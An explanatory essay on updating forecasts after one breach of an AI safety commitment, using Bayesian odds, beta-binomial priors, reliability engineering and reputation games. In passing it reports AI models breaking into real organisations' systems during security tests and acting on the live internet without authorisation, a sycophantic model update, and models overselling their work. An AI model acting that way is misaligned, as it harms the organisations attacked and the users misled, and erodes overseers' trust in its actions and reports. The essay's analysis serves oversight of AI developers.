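# Updating on a single observed breach of an AI safety commitment

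## What counts as a breach, and how can it be read?

Updating on a single breach means deciding how far one observed violation of a safety commitment should change expectations about later conduct. In AI, the violator may be a system or the company that built it, and regulators, customers, rival companies and researchers all have to make this judgment. Lenders have long faced the same problem when a borrower misses a first payment, as have governments when a treaty partner cheats once. Probability theory is relevant because it covers learning from one observation, and game theory because it deals with reputation and forgiveness. AI also allows a newer kind of evidence, since researchers can put a model back into the situation in which it misbehaved and count how often it repeats the behavior.

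A *breach* is an act or omission that violates a stated safety commitment or an accepted safety norm, whatever its cause. The definition leaves the cause open because people usually disagree about it afterwards. Some read the breach as an *isolated error*, whose causes are unlikely to recur, so it barely changes the forecast of later conduct. Others read it as a sign of a *lasting tendency*, a stable feature of a system or organisation that makes breaches more likely whenever similar conditions return.

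The two readings lead to different predictions about the next comparable occasion. Suppose a company releases an AI model without the safety report it had promised for release day. If the only employee who could sign the report was ill that week, the next release should be about as likely to include its report as it seemed before the breach. If the company skips reports whenever a competitor is about to launch, the next rushed release will probably lack one too, even if releases in quiet months include theirs. So a run of good behaviour after the breach is evidence against a tendency only if the conditions that trigger it have recurred.

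Even the people closest to an event can move from one reading to the other. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the break-ins mainly to a "harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software and settings around a model). By September Anthropic had found biased reasoning and recklessness in the same records.

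### Systems and developers

A *model* is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Developers keep retraining their models, and each release is a separate *model version*, even if the product name stays the same. An *agent* is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a long series of actions without a person approving each one.

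A system breach occurs when a model, alone or as an agent, acts outside its permitted scope, for instance by attacking a computer that wasn't part of its exercise. A developer breach occurs when a company fails to keep a promise it has published. Most of these promises appear in a *frontier safety policy*, which sets out how a company will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A typical policy sets capability thresholds, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and ties safeguards to them. Nine of the twelve policies gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

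The two kinds of breach can occur together or separately. An agent may exceed its permitted scope even though its developer kept every promise about testing, and a developer may publish a report months late for a model that has never misbehaved. The two kinds also need separate forecasts. A developer can withdraw a model version within days, after which that version's faults matter much less, but the company's habits carry over to the next version.

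### What only looks like a breach

A company that changes a commitment openly, before it falls due, has not broken it. All twelve policies in METR's survey allow for revision. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish a new version of its policy before the changes take effect and to log the differences. Revisions are routine. The survey used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, has since listed version 3.1. California's Senate Bill 53 makes the same distinction in law. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a policy, and may make a material change if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report on a new model's risks by the time it releases the model, so failing to publish the report on time, a common type of missed promise, also breaches a legal duty.

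A company that misses a deadline and then amends it has still committed a breach. Openly revising a commitment before breaking it is not a breach, but it can still be informative. If a developer loosens a threshold just as its next model is about to reach it, an observer may reasonably trust the developer's other promises less.

Some commitments are too vague to break. xAI's policy describes procedures the company "may utilize", and Google DeepMind's policy says the company will "aim to" share information with governments in certain cases. It is hard to imagine what would violate either. OpenAI makes a firmer commitment not to deploy models above a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, but it also judges what is sufficient. By contrast, Magic, which builds coding models, tied its commitment to a score of 50% on a named public test, so anyone with access to the model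 could check the score.

Comparing developers by their number of breaches penalises those who make precise promises, because they can fail visibly, while a developer with vague promises can easily keep a clean record. METR warns that an apparent gap between a company's policy and the law is not conclusive either, because the company may fall outside the law's scope or keep separate compliance documents.

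The remaining case is harm without any violation. An AI product can hurt people while its maker keeps every promise and follows every accepted norm. That may be a good reason for new rules, but it is not evidence that the maker is unreliable under the existing ones. Most entries in incident databases do not record breaches. One example is OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry on the Claude break-ins with a notice that it is not an official view. It explains its label by citing a malfunction that led to unauthorised access, without referring to any commitment. A late safety report, by contrast, is a breach even if it injures nobody.

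### A matter of degree and of scope

AI failures can fall anywhere between a freak accident and a fixed habit, and some researchers have tried to measure where. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same across runs, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes, as when it gives a different answer each time. In their formula, error equals squared bias plus variance. The share of error that comes from variance runs from 0, when all the error is consistent, to 1, when it is all inconsistent.

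They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, all well behind the best systems of late 2026. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Taken at face value, the finding about longer reasoning and more actions favours reading a bad act late in a long task as an isolated error.

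It would be a mistake to rely heavily on that, because the measure is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which can mislead. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of that model's error comes from variance, but this doesn't assure us that it lacks a harmful aim.

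Scatter can have a steady rate, which further complicates forecasting. An agent might attack an out-of-scope machine at random in one run out of a hundred. Nobody can tell which run it will be, and the run after an attack will almost certainly be clean, but ten thousand runs will still include roughly a hundred attacks. By the definition above, that is a lasting tendency, even though each attack looks random.

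Another response, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single figure for scatter combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and fixes, so two models with equal scatter might respond quite differently to the same repair. Bias is defined only relative to a right answer, so on open-ended safety questions, which resemble real breaches more than multiple-choice tests do, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied.

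How serious a breach is and how likely it is to recur are also separate questions, though discussions of misbehaving AI often conflate them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, arranges AI misbehaviour along a spectrum of seriousness. The spectrum runs from ordinary errors, such as invented facts, through cases where a model breaks a rule because doing so advances its goal, to persistent objectives hostile to human control, which no study has yet demonstrated in a deployed model. A frightening strategic act may depend on a coincidence that never happens again, even though an ordinary error may recur every day.

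It can also be unclear whose tendency a breach reveals, and the Claude break-ins could support several answers. Anthropic found the worst behaviour in one model version, Claude Mythos 5, and thought it unlikely to appear outside tasks that instruct the model to conduct a cyberattack. A single outside contractor had built all of the misconfigured tests, so part of the problem may be how a few people set up and checked their environments. Nine days before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, so the problem may also be wider than either company, perhaps in how the industry runs attack exercises.

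Each answer carries its own forecast:

- If the tendency belongs to one model version, it goes when the developer retires that version.
- If it belongs to a kind of task, newer versions may show it on that task and behave well elsewhere.
- If it belongs to a team or a contractor, it should turn up in that team's other work.
- If it belongs to the company, the next product will probably show it, even one built on a different model.
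- If it belongs to the whole industry, a customer gains nothing by switching supplier.

One event rarely settles which of these is right, and even long everyday experience may not. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes Anthropic's models as sloppy and prone to overselling their work. It cites other users who said the faults were milder in OpenAI's Codex, which would point to Anthropic as the source. But it also says that most of the complaint probably applies to other developers' models, and that difficult, hard-to-check tasks make such faults both more common and easier to see.

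### Whether "misaligned" adds a prediction

People who see a breach as a sign of a lasting tendency often call the system *misaligned*, meaning that its behaviour departs from what its makers or users intended. A made-up case from an online forum shows when the word helps with forecasting and when it doesn't.

A company makes four changes to its navigation app. The app now slightly favors routes with fewer turns, uses collision reports from social media, steers drivers away from predicted congestion more aggressively, and shows fewer alternative routes. Tests of the changes look good. Then seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road out of a ski resort. The program assigns each diverted car to one of the collisions and checks separately for each collision that the detour has room. The detour is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour, so the program allows 400 an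 hour for each collision, or 2,800 in total. The road has no mobile reception, so the company's servers receive no data about the growing jam. In two hours, 5,000 vehicles turn onto the road, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

Calling this routing program misaligned adds nothing to what we can already predict from the cause of the jam. The same version will cause the same jam whenever several collisions cluster near one detour, and the jams will stop once engineers add a check on total traffic. "Misaligned" would add a prediction if it implied that the program would overload roads in some other way after the repair, but nobody expects that of routing software. "Bug" is no better if it suggests an isolated error, because this fault is highly repeatable.

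Anthropic first attributed the break-ins to an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave open. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also refers to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Closing the accidental connection would not have prevented those actions.

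The word can also apply to the company behind the app. The company had a measure of the traffic that one collision diverted but not of the total, which suggests that it tends to test parts and neglect how they combine. This use of the word does add a prediction, but it is about a different actor, the company, and its next release.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models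 should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so this was a system breach. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days after completing the rollout, and the rollback ended the matter for that update.

The release decision is harder to dismiss. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, but it released the update because trial users liked it. OpenAI's account mentions no promise that this decision broke. Afterwards, though, the company committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials look good, so the same decision today would be a developer breach.

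An observer's *prior* is the probability they give to a hypothesis before seeing the breach, for instance that a developer habitually releases models despite its testers' doubts. The *likelihood* is how probable the breach would be if the hypothesis were true. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the breach is under one hypothesis than under another. Two observers can agree on the ratio and still disagree about the developer because they started from different priors.

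The ratio depends little on how much damage the breach did. If nearly any capable model would have attacked what looked like a simulated target, a serious break-in by one model is weak evidence about that model. Backdating a late safety report may hurt nobody, but companies with sound habits hardly ever do it, so the ratio is large. Nobody can estimate the ratio unless the hypothesis names the model version, team or company that has the lasting tendency and the conditions that bring it out, because the probability of the breach depends on both.

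## How far should one breach move a forecast?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the prior and the likelihood ratio in one multiplication. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For a breach, the rule is:

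odds after the breach = odds before the breach × likelihood ratio

Suppose there are two types of developer. An unreliable developer commits a breach in 30% of quarters, and a reliable one in 2%. An observer who knows nothing else about a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unreliable. The developer then commits a breach in its first quarter. An unreliable developer is 15 times as likely to do that as a reliable one, so the odds that this developer is unreliable rise from 1:9 to 15:9, a probability of 62.5%.

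The forecast for the next quarter is the average of the two breach rates, weighted by how probable each type is. Before the breach it was 10% of 30% plus 90% of 2%, or 4.8%. Afterwards it is 62.5% of 30% plus 37.5% of 2%, or 19.5%. The forecast has roughly quadrupled. The developer is now more likely than not to be unreliable, but it still has about an 80% chance of getting through the next quarter without a breach, because even an unreliable developer has only a 30% chance of a breach in any quarter.

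A clean quarter is also evidence, but weak. Unreliable developers have clean quarters 70% of the time and reliable ones 98% of the time, so each clean quarter multiplies the odds that a developer is unreliable by about 0.71. Ten in a row reduce the probability that it is unreliable from 10% to 0.4%, and the forecast to 2.1%. A breach in the eleventh quarter still multiplies the odds by 15, but they start much lower, so the probability rises to only 5.4% and the forecast to 3.5%. An observer who has seen the ten clean quarters can reasonably treat the breach as an isolated error, even if it is identical to the one that quadrupled the forecast for the newcomer.

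Those ten quarters must have been fully observed, because a quarter in which a breach could have gone unnoticed counts for less. The calculation also assumes that each developer's breach rate is constant, so it does not cover companies that reform after being caught or behave well only to build trust. Under this assumption, ten clean quarters and one breach give a forecast of 3.5% whether the breach came first or last. It takes about eight clean quarters to cancel one breach.

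### A range of breach rates

Real developers vary more than a two-type model allows, so a more flexible approach lets each have its own breach rate, anywhere from 0 to 100%. The prior is then a beta distribution, a curve over that range whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The average rate is a/(a+b). After each trial the observer adds one to a if there was a breach and one to b if there wasn't, so the forecast after one breach in one trial is (a+1)/(a+b+1). Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the "textbook" Bayesian model for the reliability of language models and uses it as a baseline.

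How far a breach should move the forecast depends on more than the average rate. The three priors below all average 5%.

| a and b | Breach rates this prior allows | Forecast before | After one breach | After one clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1.9 | most below 1%, a few very high | 5% | 37% | 3.3% |
| 1 and 19 | most below 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 10 and 190 | nearly all between 2% and 9% | 5% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

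Under the prior in the top row, about seven in ten developers have a breach rate below 1%, and a small minority cause most of the breaches. A developer that commits a breach therefore probably belongs to that minority. Under the prior in the bottom row, developers have similar breach rates, so a breach is almost as likely to have come from one as from another. One breach raises the forecast more when breach rates vary more around the same average. For any prior, the rise equals the variance of the breach rates divided by their average. In the two-type example, the variance is about 0.0071 and the average is 0.048, so one breach raises the forecast by 14.7 percentage points, from 4.8% to 19.5%.

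So an observer of AI developers needs to estimate how much the companies differ from each other. If competition pushes them all into similar habits, one company's breach is weak evidence about that company in particular, though it may suggest that the whole industry is worse than people thought. If some have strong internal checks and others have almost none, a single breach is much stronger evidence about the company that committed it. The small change in the bottom row is not reassuring in itself, because the observer already expected that developer to commit a breach in one quarter out of twenty.

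Carmakers use the same arithmetic. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams. The paper estimates a component's failure probability as (failures+1)/(trials+2), which is the Beta-binomial model with a and b both set to 1, so that every failure rate is equally probable at the start. In its illustrative example, three sensors each face 1,000 staged encounters with an obstacle and miss it zero times, once and twice. The estimates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The first miss doubles the estimate, but it remains very small because it is based on a thousand trials. With no earlier trials, a single failure would raise the estimate from 50% to 67%. Starting at 50% is cautious for a sensor that will be tested many times, but it would be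 a strange prior for a developer that has just published its first commitment.

Unlike a company, an AI model can often be tested repeatedly. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) shows how misleading a single trial can be. In one run through a set of tasks, an agent failed four, but it completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 attempts. The same method can also expose a persistent fault. On a collection of harmful requests, it gave a 90% probability that at least one of them gets a safe response less than 2% of the time. Because the estimate updates after every run, the evaluator can use the next run to test whichever prompt has the least certain outcome.

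### What engineers of critical software do after a failure

Engineers who assess nuclear reactor protection systems must judge them from records with few or no failures. One target used in assessing the Sizewell B power station in Britain was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Reaching 99% confidence in that figure with standard statistics takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, as Salako and Zhao (2022) note in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

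If the software fails during such a test, the natural response is to repair the fault and restart the count from zero, which discards the failure along with the successes. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) starts from this result. Suppose the requirement is a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed, and every failure rate is equally probable at the start. The software then needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If it fails once, it needs 9,229 in total, and each further failure adds roughly another 4,600.

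Outsiders judging an AI developer could follow the same rule. When a company says it has fixed the cause of a breach but nobody else can check, outsiders can keep the breach on the record and give no credit for the fix. This will sometimes be unfair to a company whose fix worked, but the company can correct that by letting someone verify it. If outsiders instead drop the breach from the record, they have no protection against a fix that failed.

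That calculation assumes that every failure rate is equally probable, which is still much more specific than anything most engineers could defend. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Salako and Muhammad repeated the calculation for an assessor who commits only to how much probability lies in each of three ranges of failure rates. In one version, the number of demands needed rose from 4,602 to 46,861 with no failures, and from 9,229 to 52,320 with one. These increases reflect how much the original result depended on the exact shape of the prior.

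A single failure reduces an assessor's worst-case confidence to zero if their stated beliefs are too incomplete. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program has no faults, but has no view about how often it would fail if it had some. One failure proves that the program has a fault. The remaining possibilities include a program that fails almost every time, so the worst-case confidence in it drops to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

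Salako and Muhammad argue that this result accurately shows what the engineer's evidence can't rule out, even though the result may seem absurd for a program that has handled thousands of demands correctly. To avoid it, the engineer needs evidence in advance that the software is very reliable even if it is imperfect. I think the same holds for AI developers' assurances.

A developer that has measured how often its model exceeds its permitted scope, and under what conditions, still has a usable estimate after the model attacks a real system, whereas one that only claimed this would never happen does not.

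What is recorded about each failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous move through. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a demanding target and accepts it when a long run without failures raises that confidence to 95%. The monitor then fails once, and the question is how many more correct decisions would bring confidence back to 95%.

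Trust can always be recovered if the log records only that a failure occurred, but recovery can be vastly harder if the log also records which kind. After a clean run of about 900 billion decisions, an assessor who knows the kind of failure needs around 10 trillion more, a thousand times as many as one who doesn't. With weaker starting beliefs, no number is enough. This is because an assessor with beliefs only about the total failure rate can't exclude the possibility that good monitors practically never fail in that particular way. The figures are illustrative, but they are a reason not to score developers by a simple count of breaches, since a count that lumps late reports together with unauthorised break-ins could make trust look easier to recover than it is.

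### When one failure makes the next likelier

Every calculation so far assumes that the trials are independent for a given breach rate. Software often violates this assumption. A first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more failures, or a car may spend an hour in weather that its sensors handle badly.

The *Klotz model*, published in 1973, is about the simplest way to allow for this. Its two parameters are the overall failure rate, x, and the probability, λ, that a failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and if it is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate. To keep the overall rate constant, the probability of a failure just after a success must be (1−λ)x/(1−x).

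With an overall rate of 5% and a λ of 50%, the forecast for the period just after a breach is 50%. Without further observations, the forecast falls to 26% for the second period, 15% for the third and about 7% for the fifth. One clean period lowers the forecast for the next to 2.6%, below the long-run average. In the two-type example, a clean quarter straight after the newcomer's breach would lower the forecast only from 19.5% to 17.2%. The results differ because the breach in that example changed the observer's opinion of the developer, whereas in the Klotz example the observer already knew the overall rate and λ and learned only that a bad spell was under way.

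If breaches come in spells, it makes sense to pause the system until the conditions behind them have passed, and there may be little reason to think worse of it a year later. If the breach instead reflects a high underlying rate, a short pause achieves nothing. One breach isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and both may be true at once.

Doubts about independence also change the value of a clean record. Salako and Zhao looked at assessors who, before a test that produced no failures, gave a 5% probability to clustering and another 5% to alternation. Their worst-case confidence at first grew almost as fast as with independent tests, then peaked and eventually declined towards zero as the successes accumulated. A very long clean run may mean that the software is excellent, but it may also mean that all the tests were easy or that the checking program was missing failures. With perfect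 clustering, a system slightly worse than the target of one failure in 10,000 would still have about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however long the testing went on.

A few early failures can, oddly, help an assessor become confident that a system is reliable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to records that contain some failures, using self-driving cars and a limit of one fatal event per 100 million miles. A mix of successes and failures rules out perfect clustering, in which every outcome would be the same. Successes after the failure then count as evidence, and confidence can approach certainty, although this takes a great deal of driving. Each additional failure increases the driving required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. But if an assessor begins at least as confident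 that outcomes cluster as that the car meets its engineering goal, a record with a few isolated failures adds no confidence, however many miles follow.

The Klotz model is restrictive too. It assumes that only the most recent outcome affects the next one, that the degree of clustering never changes, and that all failures are the same kind of event. A software update, such as a new version of an AI model, breaks the assumption that the process stays the same.

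Dependence is especially important when many copies of one model run at once. The copies are identical and often receive similar instructions, so whatever sets off a breach in one may set it off in others. Suppose each of ten thousand copies has a 1% chance of a breach on a given day. If the copies are independent, the number of breaches in a day will rarely be below 70 or above 130. If they all respond to a shared trigger that occurs on 1% of days, there will be ten thousand breaches on those days and none on the rest. The average is the same in both cases, but with a shared trigger, someone who watched for a month would probably see no breaches.

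Correlation between copies makes a large number of runs less informative. If any two copies' outcomes have a correlation of just 0.1, ten thousand simultaneous runs give about as precise an estimate of the breach rate as ten independent runs. But a breach by one copy is strong evidence about what the others will do in the same conditions.

Engineers can make failures more independent, but they have to design for it. In the example from Werling and colleagues, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect an obstacle. If the sensors fail independently, the combined system misses the obstacle about once in 90,000 encounters, and showing this takes about a hundredth of the data needed to test the system as a whole. Independence is plausible here because the sensors are a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and BMW can train their software on separate data. It would be much less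 plausible for three copies of one AI model checking each other's work.

### The objection that the prior is invented

The 10% prior in the two-type example is invented, as are the rates of 30% and 2%, so the 62.5% is only as reliable as those numbers. With the same rates, an observer who started with a 1% prior would raise the forecast for the next quarter from 2.3% to 5.7% after the breach. One who started with a 30% prior would raise it from 10.4% to 26.2%, more than 20 points above the first observer's forecast.

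One answer is to choose the prior more carefully. Risk analysts have formal procedures for getting probabilities from experts, such as describing possible failures and asking how surprised the expert would be by each. A large study of American nuclear plants used such procedures for quantities with too little data. But Salako and Muhammad point out that these methods are meant to make a judgment open to inspection and less prone to bias, and that they don't uncover a correct prior that already existed.

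Conservative inference instead uses a range of priors. If the observer can defend only a prior between 1% and 30%, the defensible forecast is a range from 5.7% to 26.2%, and a cautious observer acts on the higher figure. The width of the forecast range is also useful, because it shows how much disagreement remains after the breach.

This meets the objection only in part. The observer still has to justify the limits of the range, and a sceptic who rejects 10% as an invention may reject 30% as well. No single prior is the most pessimistic in every case, either. Salako and Muhammad call the conservatism "relative, not absolute", since the worst prior depends on the question, the statistical model and what has been observed. The method is also poor for ranking developers, because two companies with almost no track record will both look terrible under their worst-case priors, even if one is much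 better than the other. It suits a regulator deciding whether the evidence is good enough for approval, but a customer choosing between two suppliers probably needs a best estimate.

### From a forecast to a precaution

Deciding what to do takes more than a forecast. Werling and colleagues note that safety analysts often define risk as expected harm, which in the simplest case is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. On this view, a precaution that would prevent all of the harm is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm. This means the probability has to exceed the cost of the precaution divided by the harm the event would do.

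For the developer with ten clean quarters, the breach moved the forecast from 2.1% to 3.5%. Suppose another breach would do $100 million of damage, and extra outside testing, at $3 million a quarter, would reliably prevent it. The testing is worth buying if the chance of a breach in a quarter is above 3%. The observed breach raised the expected harm from $2.1 million a quarter to $3.5 million, so the testing is now worth its price. A rise of 1.4 percentage points is enough to change the decision, even though it hardly changes anyone's opinion of the company.

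A large rise in the forecast may not change whether testing is worthwhile. The newcomer's forecast rose from 4.8% to 19.5%, but if a breach would do $10 million of damage, the expected harm after the breach is only $1.95 million, and the same testing would be a waste of money. If a breach would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold is 0.3%, and both developers should have had the testing before anything went wrong. The breach may only draw attention to the missing precaution.

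Precautions rarely work perfectly. If the testing catches only half of all breaches, it prevents half as much harm, so the threshold doubles to 6% and the testing is no longer worthwhile for the developer with the long record. The calculation also counts a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Someone who gives extra weight to very large or irreversible losses should set a lower threshold.

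Using a threshold can also make disagreements about priors matter less. After the newcomer's breach, observers who started between 1% and 30% have forecasts between 5.7% and 26.2%. If the threshold is 3%, all of them should support the precaution, and they have no practical reason to settle their disagreement. If it is 10%, whether they should support it depends on their prior, and better evidence is worth gathering.

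A precaution can be temporary. For the developer with the long record, two more clean quarters would lower the forecast to 2.8%, back under the 3% threshold. But those quarters count in full only if the developer could have committed a breach in them. If the extra testing prevents every breach, a clean quarter is no evidence of what the developer would do without the testing, unless the testers also record the breaches they prevented.

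## What does a deviation reveal in a reputation model?

A fixed breach rate poorly describes a company that keeps its promises to win people's trust, because such a company may have a spotless record until keeping a promise is no longer worth it. Game theorists study this behaviour with *reputation models*. In these models, one player stays in the game for a long time and has a fixed *type*, which it knows and the other players try to infer from its actions. *Reputation Effects*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes the usual version, which has two types. A *committed type* follows one rule whatever the consequences, while an *opportunist* does whatever benefits it most over time, which may include copying the committed type. A *deviation* is a move that departs from the expected course of play, such as a broken promise by a player that has always kept its word.

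### The chain-store game

Economists first built these models to explain price wars. A monopolist has a branch in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the monopolist can share the market or start a price war. Every firm sees what happened in the earlier towns. The table gives the payoffs in one town, with a greater than 1 and b between 0 and 1.

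| What happens | Local firm earns | Monopolist earns |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 0 | a |
| The firm enters and the monopolist shares | b | 0 |
| The firm enters and the monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 |

The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that fighting the first few entrants won't frighten off the rest if everyone knows the payoffs, although it seems the obvious strategy. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the monopolist shares the market. A price war in the second-to-last town therefore can't affect the last one, so the monopolist shares there too, and the same argument works back to the first town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the next entrant would expect the monopolist to share even after a price war in every earlier town. Past behaviour doesn't affect the forecast, because the entrants have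 nothing left to learn about the monopolist.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes the result by adding a little doubt about the monopolist's payoffs. The monopolist is probably "weak", with the payoffs in the table, but it may be "strong", in which case it does better by fighting than by sharing and always fights. Suppose b is one half and the entrants think there is a 10% chance that the monopolist is strong. While at least five towns remain, even a weak monopolist would be certain to fight an entrant. Entrants stay out until the third-to-last town, where the entrant comes in. A weak monopolist now fights with probability one third, so there is a 60% chance that the monopolist will share. If it fights, the probability that it is strong rises from 10% to 25%. If it shares, that probability falls to zero, and the last two entrants also come in.

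With the same value of b, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong keeps entrants out as long as more than ten towns remain.

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, entrants suspect that the firm may follow a simple rule, either always fighting or always sharing, without weighing the costs. A firm that follows such a rule repeats its past behaviour when similar circumstances return, much like an AI system with a lasting tendency. If the entrants rule out both possibilities, they again have no reason to expect past behaviour to continue.

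### Why an opportunist imitates, and for how long

In AI, keeping a costly safety commitment, such as delaying a launch to finish promised tests, corresponds to fighting the costly price war. Launching without the tests is the deviation.

Keeping the promise costs something now and protects later income. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a price war costs the monopolist 1 and each entrant scared off is worth a. If the monopolist values income one period from now at a fraction ρ of income today, a lasting reputation is worth aρ/(1−ρ), which is more than 1 only if ρ is above 1/(a+1). Kreps and Wilson found that a weak monopolist gives in to the first entrant if ρ is below that value. Suppose a delay costs a developer 20 times what its customers' trust earns in a quarter, so that a is 0.05. Imitation is then profitable only if the developer values next quarter's income at more than 95% of this quarter's,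 and a company that is running out of cash may not value it that highly.

An opportunist's first breach is therefore also evidence about its circumstances. It tends to come when keeping the promise has become unusually burdensome, or when the company has less of a future to protect. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner expects to use it, and that firms become willing to share markets only as the end of the game approaches. A developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals might likewise place little value on their trust, even if it expected to stay in business for many years.

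Imitation also makes a clean record less informative. In the earlier two-type example, ten clean quarters were strong evidence of reliability because an unreliable developer would almost certainly have had a breach by then. But an opportunist imitating a committed developer would have a clean record too, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the record doesn't help an observer tell them apart. An observer may learn less from ten routine reports published on time than from one expensive delay that an opportunist would probably have avoided.

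### When one deviation settles the matter

In the reputation model, a strong monopolist never shares a market. If the monopolist shares once, Bayes' rule therefore reduces the probability that it is strong to zero, even for an observer who was 99% sure it was. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the entrants then ignore any later price war.

The deviation also removes the weak monopolist's reason to fight. It has no reputation left to protect, so it shares the market in every remaining town. If customers treated a developer the same way, a single breach could make the next one much more likely even if nothing inside the company had changed. But a company that expects to win back some trust still has a reason to behave well.

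This all-or-nothing result depends partly on an assumption about mistakes. Early in the game neither type would ever share, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what entrants should believe if the monopolist does. Kreps and Wilson assume that the entrants would take sharing as proof of weakness. They defend this by ruling out beliefs under which fighting makes a monopolist look less likely to be strong. They also note that the entrants' probability that the monopolist is strong only has to fall far enough, which in their example means below one in sixteen. But if a strong monopolist might occasionally share by accident, sharing once would no longer prove that a monopolist is weak.

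A reputation also depends on what observers know about each other. The economist Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a reputation can survive even if every entrant knows the monopolist is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Similarly, a developer's customers might each privately doubt its commitment but still treat it as committed until there is a public breach that each customer knows the others have seen.

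### How much a patient player can gain

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows that the reputation effect extends beyond shops and price wars. Suppose the other players give some positive probability, however small, to a long-lived player being a type that always follows the rule that player would most like to commit to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, it earns almost as much as it would if it could commit, or more. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

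A developer can surprise observers only a limited number of times by keeping its promises. Suppose customers avoid a developer when they think it is less than 50% likely to keep its next promise, and initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is committed to keeping its promises. Each time it keeps a promise they expected it to break, the probability that it is committed more than doubles. After nine such surprises, that probability is above 50%, and customers trust the developer as long as it keeps its word. If the developer is patient enough, the nine periods in which customers avoid it hardly matter to it.

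This argument needs customers to see that the developer kept its promise even while they were avoiding its product. Some promises come due only after someone has bought the product, so customers who don't buy can't see whether the developer would keep them. Fudenberg and Levine had to modify their result for games of this kind. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) emphasises that the player must also expect with high probability to be in the game for a very long time. A start-up that may close or be sold within a year has much less reason to keep its promises through nine periods of distrust.

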